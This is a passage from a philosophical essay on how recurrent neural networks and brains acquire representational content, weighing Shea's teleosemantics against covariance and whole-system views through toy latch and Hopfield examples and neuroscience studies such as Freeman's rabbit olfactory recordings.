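(a) S produces F in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions, and

(b) either producing F in the past has stabilised it, through natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of the individual organism, or somebody designed S to produce F.

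Outputs include movements and their consequences in the world, such as obtaining juice. Condition (a) excludes a rifle's firing pin, which does one thing in response to one cause. Condition (b) lists particular processes because a more general definition would include too much. The philosopher Larry Wright had proposed that F is a function of S if F results from S being there and S is there because it does F. Under this definition, if a leaky gas hose remains in place because it poisons everyone who comes to mend it, poisoning people is one of its functions.

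Shea counts learning as a source of task functions, which separates his account from purely evolutionary versions of teleosemantics. A child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile acquires a task function, even if clapping never helped any ancestor. Shea also includes design for completeness, but he doesn't use it to explain where content comes from, because design depends on what the designer had in mind.

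The latch as wired barely meets condition (a). Shea doesn't count slightly different values of one kind of input as different inputs, so pulses of 2.3 and 2.7 count as one input. Adding a microphone that sends a pulse when the hinges creak would help, because the lamp could then light by two routes. Even without the microphone the latch might have content, since Shea's conditions are sufficient and he doesn't claim they are necessary.

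### Exploitable relations

The second part concerns what Shea calls exploitable relations, which are relations between internal states and the world that a system can use. He discusses two, correlation and structural correspondence (a match between relations among internal states and relations among the things represented). For correlation, he requires only that a state raise or lower the probability of some condition, for the same underlying reason throughout the region where the system operates. He drops Dretske's original requirement that the probability be 1.

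For Shea, a state's content depends on the correlations that directly explain how the system's internal processing achieves its task functions, without relying on a further correlation. His simplest example is a machine that moves along a line to a charging point. One register, r, correlates with the machine's position. Another, t, varies at random until the machine happens to recharge. Recharging fixes its value, so t then correlates with the charger's location. The machine computes t − r, which sets its speed. Register r also correlates with activity in the machine's sensors, but this correlation helps explain how the machine reaches the charger only because sensor activity correlates with position. The correlation with position explains it directly, so r represents position. If noise in r makes the machine stop in the wrong place, r has misrepresented the machine's position.

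Covariance thus still helps determine content, but a state doesn't necessarily represent whatever it correlates with most strongly. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, had already noted that a state may represent predators even if it correlates better with a pattern of shadow on the retina, and even if it indicates only a small chance that a predator is present.

This helps rule out the last strong pulse and the odd number of strong pulses, two rivals to the door that covariance alone could not exclude. If the task is to get the porter to an open door, both matter only because they correlate with the door being open. The correlation with the door directly explains the porter's success. In the security firm's buildings, where the task is to stop thieves, the same reasoning gives Millikan's answer. An open door makes a thief more likely, and that correlation directly explains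 why the wiring spread.

Shea applies the account to a recurrent circuit in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, which Mante and colleagues studied in 2013. The monkeys watched coloured, moving dots. A cue determined whether they would get juice for an eye movement that matched the dots' most common colour or their main direction of motion. The circuit kept information about both, but only the relevant one influenced the choice. On Shea's account, the circuit's activity represents colour and motion rather than states of the sensory cortex, because colour and motion directly explain how the monkeys got juice. The activity still represents colour on motion trials, when this has little or no effect. Shea accepts some indeterminacy in the content. For example, "most of the dots are red" and "the moving surface in the middle is mostly red" explain the monkeys' success equally well.

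### Whether training confers functions

Most artificial networks get their weights from gradient descent. Engineers run the network on examples and measure its errors with a single number called the loss. They then calculate how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjust all the weights a little to lower the loss.

Suppose we train a latch whose feedback weight starts at 0.5. The door sends pulses of +2.5 and −2.5, and the target a few steps later is +1 if the door is open and −1 if it is shut. At 0.5 the state fades almost to zero, so the error is large, and raising the weight reduces it. Above 1, the latch can hold its state, but above about 2.53 a pulse of 2.5 can no longer flip it, and the errors return. Training therefore favours a weight between 1 and about 2.53, and the resulting attractors exist because they lowered the loss.

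This looks like the learning in Shea's condition (b), and in 2013 he listed what a system has been trained to do among the ordinary natural facts from which content might be constructed. Shea doesn't require learning to work by trial and selection, so gradient descent can qualify even though it calculates a change in the weights without trying out rival networks. He also lets near misses and unpleasant outcomes count as feedback, which matters because only errors change the weights under a squared-error loss. When an output exactly matches its target, the weights don't change, so success explains why they stay where they are.

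It is harder to say what a network's function is, because the loss measures agreement with the training data, while the people who train the network usually want something more. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program called SmartCredit, which learns from millions of old cases to reproduce the scores that human credit assessors gave. It gives an applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. That score could be about her creditworthiness or about what an assessor would have said. If the assessors were prejudiced against people from Lucie's district, and she would in fact repay her loan, the score may match what an assessor would have said but misrepresent her creditworthiness.

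Training alone favours the assessors, because agreeing with them lowered the loss. Creditworthiness comes in through the bank, which may have commissioned the program to measure it or may keep using the program because its loans get repaid. Shea allows a system to have conflicting task functions. For instance, a rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres, although this does not help it survive. So SmartCredit might have both functions, and whether 550 is an error would depend on which one is in question. Landau and Keren similarly ask whether it makes sense to assess a large language model's content without specifying a task.

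### By-products and unfamiliar inputs

A heart makes noise as well as pumping blood, but making noise isn't its function. Trained networks have by-products too. If every pulse in training had strength 2.5, two weak pulses of 1.3 in a row will still flip the latch, but this never affected the loss. Even if someone then used the latch to detect pairs of weak pulses, and it did so well, it wouldn't represent them on a teleosemantic account. It is hard to tell which states of a large network are by-products. If removing a state raises the loss, that shows what the state contributes now, but it is only indirect evidence of why training produced it.

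Shea, following Millikan, allows content to extend to some inputs from outside the training data if they continue a familiar pattern. Someone who has learned from a few trees that the number of rings gives the age will be right about a tree with 42 rings, even if they have never seen one before, because the same process produces all the rings. Similarly, a pulse of 2.6 can make the latch represent an open door even if no training pulse had that strength.

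The extension fails if the underlying reason no longer applies. If the porter moves the sensor from the door to a window, then on Usher's covariance theory the upper state is immediately about the window. On a historical account, it is still about the door, and often false, until some new process gives it another function. An animal would soon learn from the change, but a deployed network with fixed weights cannot. Any new function must therefore come from its users, perhaps because they intended the move or because they keep the network for how well it works at the window.

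### Identical weights with different histories

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact molecular duplicate of a person, which he called Swampman. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on a purely evolutionary account its states have no content, even after a long life.

The case is easy to reproduce with latches, which differ only in their feedback weight. Suppose engineers train one latch on a door and another on a kettle switch, and both end up with a weight of 2. Someone sets a third latch's weight by rolling dice and also gets 2. All three respond identically to every input. On a historical account, the first latch's upper state is about a door, the second's is about a kettle, and the third's is about nothing. Somebody would therefore need to know how a network was trained, as well as its weights, to work out the content. A copy of a trained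 network's file can plausibly inherit the original's functions, because the copy has its weights as a result of the original's training.

Many people find this hard to accept, since the three latches will always behave alike in the same circumstances. Shea replies that content is supposed to explain success and failure. He imagines two monkeys that have just appeared by chance, one reaching for grapes and the other reaching 15 degrees to the right of them. Neither has succeeded or failed yet, because nothing makes grapes the target. Once the monkeys interact with the world, the first monkey's reaching brings food and persists because it does, so a later miss by that monkey can count as an error. The second monkey's reaching brings no grapes, so it still has nothing to get right or wrong. Because recent learning is enough for content, Shea's Swampman begins to acquire contentful states soon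 after it appears.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, had already made content in artificial neural networks depend partly on how the network developed. He accepted that one could drop this requirement, but thought this would weaken the reason for attributing content to the network at all. That seems right if the purpose of attributing content is to explain why the network succeeds at a task. If the purpose is only to predict the network's next state, the weights and inputs are enough, and neither history nor content is needed.

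A teleosemantic account can also keep function and drop history. Cao describes a synchronic proposal, on which a trait's function is what it is currently under selection pressure to do. The third latch could then have a function as soon as someone was ready to replace it for getting the door wrong. Shea rejects forward-looking functions, partly because too many effects would be stabilised in some circumstances or other. That objection is weaker against a proposal limited to pressures that exist now. Shea also objects that future benefits cannot explain why a system came to behave as it does. This objection still applies, because nothing about the door explains why the dice gave a 2.

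### Whether the account presupposes representation

Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that the major theories of content, including teleosemantics, cannot explain how a system without representations first comes to have them. Wu accepts that natural selection itself involves no representation. But for selection to give a state content, something must already use the state to guide behaviour in the right way, which Wu takes to mean using it as a representation. The theory would therefore start from the kind of system it was meant to explain, and explaining that starting point with the same concepts would raise the same problem again. Wu extends the criticism to Shea's account because it assigns content only to states within a suitable architecture.

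The trained latch is a possible counterexample. Before training, the lamp already responded to whether h was above 0, but this connection was only causal. Shea likewise holds that consumers react to a state without interpreting it. Training then raised the feedback weight because that lowered the loss, and no step required the latch to represent anything beforehand. The counterexample is less clean because people, who already have representations, chose the targets.

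Wu would likely reply that this describes a physical process without explaining why its result counts as a representation. Shea's answer is that, given the history, the result's correlation with the door explains success and its failures to match the door explain failure. Whether this is enough depends on what one means by representation. Wu is asking about states that a system handles according to what they are about, and whose errors count as failures within the system's own organisation. The latch cannot detect its own errors, so it may have no such states. But Shea claims only to explain representations simpler than beliefs and conscious thoughts. Wu's argument therefore counts more against extending Shea's account to richer kinds of thought than against applying it to simple systems.

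### An attractor that training never selected

Suppose engineers train a latch to record whether a door has opened since midnight. The latch starts each night at exactly 0, and its only input is a pulse of 1.8 each time the door opens. The target is 0 before the first pulse and 1 afterwards. Training raises the feedback weight so that the upper state lasts, and the engineers stop training when the weight reaches 2. Because the equation is symmetrical, the latch now also has a lower attractor at about −0.9575. The latch never entered that state in training, so the state contributed nothing to the loss.

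One night a stray input of −0.2 pushes the latch slightly below 0, and within six steps it falls to about −0.95. When the door opens, the pulse of 1.8 raises the latch only to about −0.11, and it falls again. The lamp stays dark, although the same pulse would have lit it if the latch had been at 0.

If the lower attractor is a vehicle in its own right, it has no content on Shea's account, because its correlations explain none of the latch's past successes. It also doesn't extend a familiar pattern, since no state below 0 correlated with anything during training. The latch fails at its task, but the lower state doesn't misrepresent the door. Likewise, finding a stable state in a much larger network would not show that the state represented anything, although it could acquire a function later if retraining or continued use preserved it for its effects.

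But the vehicle could instead be any value of h at or below 0, since the lamp responds the same way to all of them. Training selected for the latch staying in that range while the door was shut, so the lower state would also have the content "not opened", and would be false once the door opened. However, the failed pulse shows that the latch itself responds differently at 0 and at −0.9575, which counts against treating them as the same vehicle. Function cannot determine which answer is right until something else determines which states count as the same vehicle. Shea proposed in 2003 that the vehicles in feedforward networks are clusters of activation states, but a state that never occurred in training does not belong to any cluster that training formed.

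## Attractors as the bearers of content

Even when a latch works normally, it is unclear which states count as one vehicle. In the run with a pulse of 2.5, the latch takes the values 0.526, 0.783 and 0.916 on its way to the upper attractor. If the vehicle is the exact value at each moment, the latch has a new vehicle at every step, and it would be odd if each one separately meant that the door is open. If the vehicle is the attractor itself, nothing represents the open door during the first few steps, although the lamp is already lit. If it is the basin, the representation begins with the first step. But basins move with the input, and under a constant input of 0.5 the boundary is at about −0.585, so a value of −0.3 belongs to the upper basin while the lamp is still dark. The vehicle could also be the whole path from the pulse to the upper state.

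Larger networks add two more candidates, the single unit and the cluster of similar hidden states.

### Clusters of hidden states

Shea argued in 2003 against treating each hidden unit as standing for some feature of the input, and a pattern across the units as a combination of those features, as many researchers have done. The inputs that activate a given unit often have little in common, so its content would be a long disjunction. Two networks that learn the same task from different starting weights would rarely share any contents. Even an untrained network with random weights would have contents, because each of its units responds more to some inputs than to others.

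He proposed clusters instead. To find them, an investigator runs the training inputs through the finished network and records each hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The points for correctly classified inputs tend to form clusters, and each cluster is a vehicle of content. It represents the task-relevant property that the inputs in it share and other inputs lack. In NETtalk, a network that learned to convert written English into speech sounds, the hidden states for vowels were separate from those for consonants, although the training targets were individual sounds. If a new input lands in the vowel cluster and isn't a vowel, the network has misrepresented it.

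Shea gives two reasons for preferring clusters. Nearby hidden states have similar effects on the next layer whatever the weights are, so closeness matters to how the network works. Clusters also help explain how networks handle inputs that were not in their training data. If a new input falls into an existing cluster because it shares a relevant property with the training inputs there, the network's correct response is not an accident.

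Different networks can apparently share clusters. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with one to ten hidden units and several input encodings to sort 627 colour samples into five colours. Those with at least three hidden units all arranged the samples in much the same way, judging by which pairs were closest together. Shea points out that this test measures distances rather than clusters, so two networks could pass it without having clusters.

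In a multistable network, the distance between states is a poor guide to what they represent. In the latch, −0.05 and 0.05 are close together but on opposite sides of the boundary, while 0.05 and 0.95 are far apart but end up in the same place. For feedforward networks, Shea suggested weighting distances by the difference they make to the next layer's response. The closest equivalent to a next layer in a recurrent network is the same network at later steps, so applying this weighting over many steps groups states into basins, according to where they end up. Shea himself extends the proposal to networks with feedback by treating as vehicles either attractors or the few main patterns of change that account for the network's behaviour.

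### Stable states as representations

In *The Dynamics of Neural Populations Capture the Laws of the Mind*, the neuroscientist Gregor Schöner (2019) reaches a similar view from the timing of brain activity. He notes that the eyes jump about three times a second, so the visual input changes every 300 milliseconds, while what people seem to see stays largely the same. On its own, activity in a population of neurons changes within 100 to 350 milliseconds, so something must hold it steady for a thought to last for seconds. Schöner proposes that recurrent connections do this. Through them, neurons excite others that respond to similar things and inhibit those that respond to different things.

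With this wiring, a population can sustain a localised peak of activity. For instance, if the neurons respond to different directions of movement, a stable peak among those that prefer 40 degrees can represent that direction after the stimulus has gone. The peak is the vehicle of this content, and it can persist while the activity of individual neurons varies. Schöner compares this with a laser, in which a single wave governs when some 10²² atoms emit light. When a stable state loses its stability, the population moves to another. Schöner uses these transitions to explain decisions and sequences of thought.

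This is a good argument that stable states are suited to carry content, since a representation that vanished within a third of a second would be little use for planning. But stability alone does not determine what the content is. The peak represents 40 degrees because of what the neurons respond to, and Schöner attributes the link between population activity and behaviour to the neurons' connections with the senses and muscles. His account of what a peak means is therefore close to a covariance account.

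The philosopher John Searle objected that the symbols in a computer have meaning only because people interpret them. In reply, Hermann Moisl's *Dynamical Systems Implementation of Intrinsic Sentence Meaning* (2022) proposes that a physical system could have sentence meanings that do not depend on any observer. In the model, the words of a sentence arrive one after another and drive a set of interacting neural networks with feedback towards a point attractor, which is the sentence's meaning. The model does not use the nested phrases of standard grammar, and one can interpret it as a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them.

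An attractor exists whether or not anyone is watching, so the proposal may give the sentence a vehicle that doesn't depend on an observer. It is less clear that it gives the sentence a meaning, because the latch that someone set by rolling dice has the same two attractors as the latch trained on a door. In *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, Moisl describes a long tradition in which mental representations are meaningful because interaction with the environment causes them. If so, the meaning comes from the causal connection rather than the attractor, and the problems of distance and disjunction return.

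### Too discrete and too few

Chris Eliasmith, whose covariance theory was discussed earlier, has criticised attractors as a basis for thought. His target is dynamicism, a movement in cognitive science that proposed replacing talk of computation and representation with models of continuous change in a few variables. When pressed about language, its supporters often suggested that concepts are attractors with their basins. In *Attractive and In-Discrete*, Eliasmith (2001) takes up the mathematician David Mumford's objection that a system cannot be partly in one basin and partly in another. Concepts would then be all-or-nothing, like the symbols dynamicists wanted to eliminate.

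Eliasmith adds that there would be too few attractors to represent all our concepts. An average adult knows well over 15,000 words, and children of about two learn two or three a day, but typical dynamicist models have three to eight variables, and systems with so few variables generally have few attractors. Blurring the boundaries with noise or probability would make concepts less rigid, but it would leave room for even fewer concepts.

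Eliasmith accepts that the second objection applies only to small systems, and he thinks large neural networks escape it. A Hopfield network, a standard model of memory, can hold about 0.14 random patterns per unit, so 15,000 patterns would need around 110,000 units, far fewer than the number of neurons in a human brain.

Mumford's point is harder to avoid, but it may not be an objection. *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) treats the discreteness as useful. Because basins don't overlap, a short label such as a person's name is enough to specify an attractor, even if the attractor is a detailed pattern over a vast number of neurons. The brain could store the label and use it later to push activity into the right basin, though differences within the basin would be lost, as in the latch. Also, not all attractors are isolated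 points. Schöner's peak is either present or absent, but its position can vary continuously, much like a state on a line attractor.

### An attractor nobody stored

The porter now gets a camera that reduces each visitor to eight yes-or-no features, and a Hopfield network to identify the three tenants, Anna, Ben and Clara. Their features are

- Anna (A): `++++----`
- Ben (B): `++--++--`
- Clara (C): `+-+-+-+-`

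Each of the network's eight units has the value +1 or −1. The weight between units i and j is

w(i,j) = (A(i)A(j) + B(i)B(j) + C(i)C(j)) / 8,

and no unit has a connection to itself. Units 1 and 2 have equal values in two of the patterns and opposite values in the third, so the weight between them is 1/8. Units 1 and 8 differ in all three, so theirs is −3/8. The camera sets the starting values. The units then update one at a time, each adding up the other units' values multiplied by the weights and taking the sign of the total.

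The three patterns are orthogonal, so any two agree in exactly four places. When the network is in one of them, every unit receives a total input of 5/8 in the direction of its current value, so no unit changes. But a fourth pattern, the majority mixture, is also stable. It gives each unit the value it has in at least two of the three patterns.

| Unit | A | B | C | Mixture | Total input in the mixture |
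|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | 9/8 |
| 2 | + | + | − | + | 1/8 |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | 1/8 |
| 4 | + | − | − | − | −1/8 |
| 5 | − | + | + | + | 1/8 |
| 6 | − | + | − | − | −1/8 |
| 7 | − | − | + | − | −1/8 |
| 8 | − | − | − | − | −9/8 |

The mixture `+++-+---` agrees with each stored pattern in six places out of eight, so unit 2, for example, receives 4/8 from each of A and B and −4/8 from C. Subtracting 3/8, because the unit has no connection to itself, leaves 1/8. Each unit's total input has the same sign as its current value, so the mixture is a fixed point.

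With only eight units, none of these patterns is very robust. If unit 2 flips while the network is in the mixture, the network returns to the mixture only when unit 2 updates before unit 7. Otherwise it ends up in Clara's pattern. The stored patterns are vulnerable in the same way. With three copies of each unit, 24 in all, the network corrects any single flip regardless of update order, so the mixture is an attractor in the full sense. Both versions of the network have fourteen stable states: the three stored patterns, their three mirror images, and eight mixtures of patterns and mirror images.

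On a covariance account, the content of the mixture depends on who triggers it. If nobody ever does, no statistics relate it to anyone, so it has no content. Suppose a courier with the features `+++-+---` starts to visit every week. The mixture is now better evidence of the courier than any other state, so on Usher's theory it represents her just as pattern A represents Anna, even though nobody stored the courier's features.

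A teleosemantic account does distinguish the stored patterns from the mixture. The mixture is a by-product, because the rule cannot make these three patterns stable without making the mixture stable too. When the network settles into the mixture, it fails to identify a tenant, but it doesn't misidentify the visitor. The cluster proposal leads to the same conclusion, since no tenant's features produced the mixture and it is equally far from the three patterns they did produce. It is less obvious why the stored patterns have functions. The rule calculates the weights directly, without feedback on whether the network identifies anyone correctly. The functions would have to come from the designer, from the porter's continued use of the network, or, in a brain with a similar learning rule, from natural selection of the rule itself.

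Dynamical accounts disagree about whether the mixture has content. On accounts where a state gets its content from its relations to the network's other states, the mixture may well have some, perhaps "someone who looks a bit like all three". On accounts where no content is needed to explain the network, the same weights explain all fourteen states, and there is no further question about what the mixture represents.

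The teleosemantic answer seems best before the courier appears, since the mixture exists only because of arithmetic. The mixture also causes trouble for Moisl's proposal if being a point attractor is enough for having a meaning, because a network that stored three sentences in this way would have a fourth meaning that belonged to no sentence.

### Networks that never settle

Some networks finish computing before they reach an attractor, or never reach one. Ji and colleagues describe recordings by Churchland and colleagues from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for a target. The activity rotated through state space, although a reach is not a rhythmic movement. Churchland and colleagues suggested that the brain builds muscle commands from oscillations. If so, the commands depend on the path the activity takes, and someone who waited for the activity to settle would miss them.

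A possible reply is that such networks are still heading for an attractor, which moves as the input changes. This is often true, but it doesn't make the attractor the vehicle. Consider a unit that moves halfway towards its input at every step:

h(t+1) = (h(t) + x(t+1)) / 2,

where each input is 0 or 1 and h starts at 0. Under a constant input of 1 its attractor is 1, and under a constant input of 0 it is 0. The attractor therefore reflects only the current input. But after the inputs 1, 1, 0, the unit is at 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary, and the digits after the point give the inputs in reverse order. Everything the unit retains about the past lies in how far it still is from its attractor.

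Shea's extension allows for this, because he accepts that a process unfolding in time can be a vehicle of content. He cites a recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman trained on sentences. Researchers explained the network's behaviour by a few main components of its path through state space. It is hard to say where one such vehicle ends and the next begins, because a path can be cut anywhere and has no equivalent of the basin that separates an attractor from its neighbours.

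### States that depend on the observer

Researchers have often tried to explain a trained recurrent network by extracting a finite-state machine from it. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, treat each region as one state of the machine, and record which region follows which under each input. John Kolen objected in the 1990s that the resulting machine can depend as much on how the space is divided as on the network. He and Jordan Pollack later argued that the number of states a physical system appears to have and the kind of computation it appears to perform depend on how someone observes it.

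Dividing the halving unit's range at 0.5 produces a machine with two states that stores the last input. Dividing it into quarters produces four states that store the last two inputs, and dividing it into eighths produces eight states that store the last three. All these machines describe the unit correctly, so if a machine's states are the vehicles of content, the observer who chooses the division decides how many vehicles there are.

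The latch is different because its own dynamics divide its range at 0. This is the best reply to the objection, and it applies to any network whose basins match the states of the machine. The reply has limits, because a pulse of 1.3 flips the latch up only if it comes straight after another one. For an observer who uses weak pulses, "down" doesn't determine what the next pulse will do, so the machine needs more than two states.

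Noise and the task also constrain the division of states into regions. If the halving unit varies at random by 0.01 at each step, only about the last five inputs remain readable, so finer divisions mark differences that later processing could not use. Eliasmith makes a similar point about neurons, reporting that they transmit only about three to seven bits per spike, however finely one measures the timing. The task sets a lower limit on how fine the division must be. If two histories require different answers to the same later inputs, a network that reliably gives the right answers cannot be in the same state after both, so an observer who puts these states in one region is mistaken. Many divisions may remain between the two limits.

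In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace raises a related problem for realists about vehicles, such as Shea. Their case for realism depends on finding the same pattern of activity in different systems, and Mace argues that it is unclear which measure of sameness to use. Laakso and Cottrell's ranking of distances is one measure. Another could compare which states lead to the same attractor. The two could give different results for the latch, where neighbouring values on either side of 0 lead to different attractors. For networks with attractors, the second measure is the better choice because it tracks what the network goes on to do.

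### Distinct contents without distinct parts

Even if the states of a network fall into definite groups, a single state may carry several contents at once. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston argues that many philosophers and neuroscientists expect each of these contents to have its own part of the brain. He calls this view algorithmic homuncularism and attributes it to Shea. It holds that each content in the algorithm that explains a behaviour has a physically distinct vehicle, and that each step of the algorithm is a causal interaction between those vehicles.

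One of his examples is the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in choosing between rewards. In a model that fits the view, some cells represent the options and their values, and others use these to compute the value of the chosen option. Hunt and colleagues recorded from monkeys as they chose between options with different benefits and costs. They used principal components analysis, which finds a few patterns that account for most of the variation in the recordings. One component reflected how quickly activity rose during a trial, and activity rose faster when the values were high. Once the researchers accounted for this component, the chosen value explained nothing further about the cells' responses. The apparent chosen-value cells might therefore just reflect the whole population speeding up. The values of particular options still helped explain the responses, so the result counts against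 one proposed stage, not against representation in the area generally.

Rich and Wallis found that activity in the same area switched back and forth between representing the values of the two pictures on offer. When the values were close, it switched more often and the monkeys took longer to choose. Burnston concludes that the comparison continues until the choice is made and isn't a separate stage.

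His main case is the prefrontal circuit from the colour-or-motion experiment. Most of its cells responded to some mixture of colour, motion, the cue and the eventual choice. Mante and colleagues could separate these only as directions in the state space of the whole population. Shea describes the circuit as having one vehicle for the cue and another that varies along two dimensions, colour and motion. Burnston asks why colour and motion shouldn't each have their own vehicle, or why there shouldn't be a single vehicle with three dimensions. Shea answers that combining the cue with the inputs would explain less about how the circuit performs the task. Burnston replies that this is a reason to prefer a description but doesn't show that the circuit has those parts.

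The dispute is clearer in a network of two units with the values c + m and c − m, where c is the balance of colours and m is the direction of motion. Neither unit represents colour alone. Their average is c and half their difference is m, so raising both units equally changes the colour value without changing the motion value. Burnston is right that no physical part carries colour, but the two values are as independent as if each had its own unit. Shea can accept this, since his clusters were always patterns across a whole layer. So the objection succeeds against the claim that vehicles are distinct groups of cells, but not against the claim that a system has distinct vehicles.

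Burnston also argues that the circuit has no distinct stages, because its state always has some position on the colour, motion, cue and choice axes. This argument seems weaker. A position near the middle of the choice axis at the start of a trial is not yet a choice, and when motion is relevant, evidence about motion then pushes the activity towards one end. The steps have a real causal order, even though the same cells take part throughout. But they overlap, so Shea would have to give up any suggestion that one finishes before the next begins.

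Burnston replaces homuncularism with a similar view. He holds that a neural system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics and these effects lead it to perform its task. This condition suits mixed populations and doesn't require the activity to settle. It also excludes the Hopfield mixture before the courier appears, since no variation among the tenants leads to that mixture. But it starts from contents the investigator already has in mind. It also doesn't solve the distance problem, because an open door has no effect on the latch distinct from that of the pulse it causes.

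## Content fixed by the whole system

The three tenants in the porter's Hopfield network share one set of weights, so nobody can point to the connections that store Anna and no one else. Some philosophers and neuroscientists draw a general conclusion from facts like this. They hold that what a state is about depends on the whole network it belongs to. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

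1. Which states are attractors, and where their basins lie, depends on all of the network's connections.
2. A state's effects depend on which attractor the network reaches from it.
3. A state's content depends on its effects.
4. Therefore, a state's content depends on all of the network's connections.

If this is right, a covariance account leaves something out, because it considers only a state and whatever the state correlates with.

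### Testing the premises

Suppose a fourth tenant, Dan, moves in. His features are `++++---+`, which match Anna's except for the eighth. Storing his pattern by the same rule raises or lowers each of the 28 weights by 1/8. When the network is in Anna's pattern, unit 8 now receives a total input of +2/8 instead of −5/8, so it flips and the network settles into Dan's pattern. Storing Dan's pattern has therefore stopped Anna's from being an attractor.

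This supports the first premise, but Ben's and Clara's patterns are still fixed points. In each of them, every unit receives an input of at least 2/8 in the direction of its current value. So an attractor can depend on all the connections and still stay the same when some of them change. The latch is similar, since it has an upper and a lower attractor at any feedback weight above 1. The premise also fails for networks with separate parts. If two latches are in the same box with no wires between them, the attractors of one don't depend on the weight of the other.

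The second premise is false as stated, because the porter's lamp lights before the latch reaches its attractor, and the halving unit never settles. A simple repair is to say that a state's effects depend on the path the network takes from it, and that the connections and later inputs determine that path. The conclusion still follows, and the argument now covers networks that never settle.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. On Usher's theory, a state's content depends on what makes the state probable, not on its effects. For Millikan, content does depend on effects, but only on those that helped the consumer succeed in the past. The premise fits best with conceptual role semantics, the view that a state's content is its role in the system's processing. Even then, a proponent has to specify which effects belong to the role. For example, if lighting the lamp is the only effect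 that counts, a connection that doesn't affect the lamp doesn't affect the content either.

### Explaining a correlation or fixing a content

A covariance theorist can accept that content depends on the connections and still deny that the connections are part of what fixes it. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on the width of the tube and on how much the glass expands. These facts explain why the height varies with temperature, but the reading is about temperature because the two are correlated, however the maker achieved that. Similarly, storing Dan changed which visitors send the network into which state. If any contents changed as a result, the change in correlations is enough to explain it.

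We can test this reply by changing the connections while keeping the correlation the same. A latch with a feedback weight of 2.3 has its upper state at about 0.978 instead of 0.958. But a pulse of 2.5 flips both latches, so in ordinary use they go up and down together as the door opens and shuts. It would be odd to say their upper states were about different things.

The opposite test is to move the sensor from the door to a window, which changes the correlation without changing the network's connections. A whole-system theorist who counts only those connections must say the content stays the same. A theorist who also counts the sensor and the window as part of the system can say the content changes, but that account then includes the correlation.

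The reply therefore refutes the claim that connections fix content on their own. But connections can still help determine what the vehicles are, even if something else determines what the vehicles are about. To measure what a state correlates with, we must first know which values count as the same state, and in the latch the feedback determines that.

### Odours in the rabbit's olfactory bulb

The best-known evidence for a whole-system view comes from Walter Freeman's laboratory at Berkeley, which recorded electrical activity from the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* (1987), which Freeman wrote with the philosopher Christine Skarda, interprets these recordings as showing that each odour a rabbit has learned to recognise has its own attractor, a repeating oscillation across the bulb. The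 attractors appear when the rabbit inhales and vanish when it exhales. An odour selects an attractor by placing the bulb in that attractor's basin. Between breaths the activity is chaotic, meaning irregular but not random, which leaves the bulb free to respond to the next sample of air.

An earlier paper, *Spatial EEG Patterns, Non-linear Dynamics and Perception* (Freeman and Skarda, 1985), describes an experiment on six rabbits. Each rabbit smelled an odour for three seconds and received a brief electric shock half a second before the odour ended. An array of 64 electrodes on the bulb recorded how the strength of the oscillation varied from place to place. The experimenters switched to a new odour in the fourth session and to another in the seventh. Each time, the spatial pattern changed and then settled into a new form within three sessions. In the tenth session they brought back the first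 odour, and the bulb developed another new pattern instead of returning to the original one.

Slow drift is unlikely to explain the changes, since the patterns stayed the same for months in rabbits that were not learning. Odours without a shock didn't change them, and neither did shocks paired with sights or sounds. But it is hard to treat these as patterns for particular odours, because by the third session with an odour, the pattern during the odour no longer differed significantly from the pattern just before it, although the rabbits clearly still detected the odour. The pattern that changed with learning was therefore present with or without the odour.

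A later experiment with better measurements did find differences between odours. Five thirsty rabbits each went through three stages of six sessions. In every stage, water followed one odour but not the other.

| Stage | Odour followed by water | Odour without water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | C | B |
| 3 | C | A |

The electrodes covered about a fifth of the bulb's surface, and each recording lasted 76 milliseconds, about the length of the response to a single inhalation. The experimenters removed the irregular recordings, which in one set of sessions were 48% of those made during an odour. A statistical procedure then used the strength of the oscillation at each electrode to sort the remaining recordings by what the rabbit was smelling. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 86% and averaged 73%, compared with 33% for guessing. No electrode mattered much more than any other. Accuracy fell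 steadily as the experimenters removed electrodes at random, as one would expect if the information were spread evenly over the bulb.

Odour B matters most to the whole-system argument. It smelled the same in the first and second stages and brought no water in either. Yet Skarda and Freeman report that the entire set of patterns appeared to change whenever the experimenters introduced a new rewarded odour or stopped rewarding an old one. If B's pattern changed too, learning about C altered the response to B, much as storing Dan altered the response to Anna. However, the change between stages was only 7% as large as the ordinary variation between sessions within a stage. This figure also covers all the patterns together, so it doesn't show how much B's own pattern changed.

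Skarda and Freeman conclude that whatever meaning the patterns have lies in the organisation of the entire brain. A covariance theorist can reply that the patterns did correlate with the odours within each stage, since otherwise the statistical procedure could not have sorted them. The theorist can also draw on a commentary published with Skarda and Freeman's article, in which the computer scientist John Barnden suggested that the rest of the brain could extract some invariant part or aspect of each pattern and use it as a symbol. This is more plausible because the patterns changed only slightly.

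The patterns might correlate with what an odour means for the animal as well as with its smell. Later recordings from single cells support this. According to the review *Computation in the olfactory system* (2005), the responses of the bulb's output cells in behaving animals depend substantially on what an odour leads to. This could explain a change in the pattern for A, which was followed by water in the first stage and not in the third, but it could not explain a change in the pattern for B, which was never followed by water.

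But even a large change in B's pattern would be a change of vehicle, and we would need a further argument to show that the content had changed. A word keeps its meaning when a publisher adopts a new spelling for it. The recordings are reasonable evidence that learning one odour affects the brain's response to others, as we would expect from the first premise, but they don't show that the rabbits' states came to be about anything different.

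### Positions in a space of states

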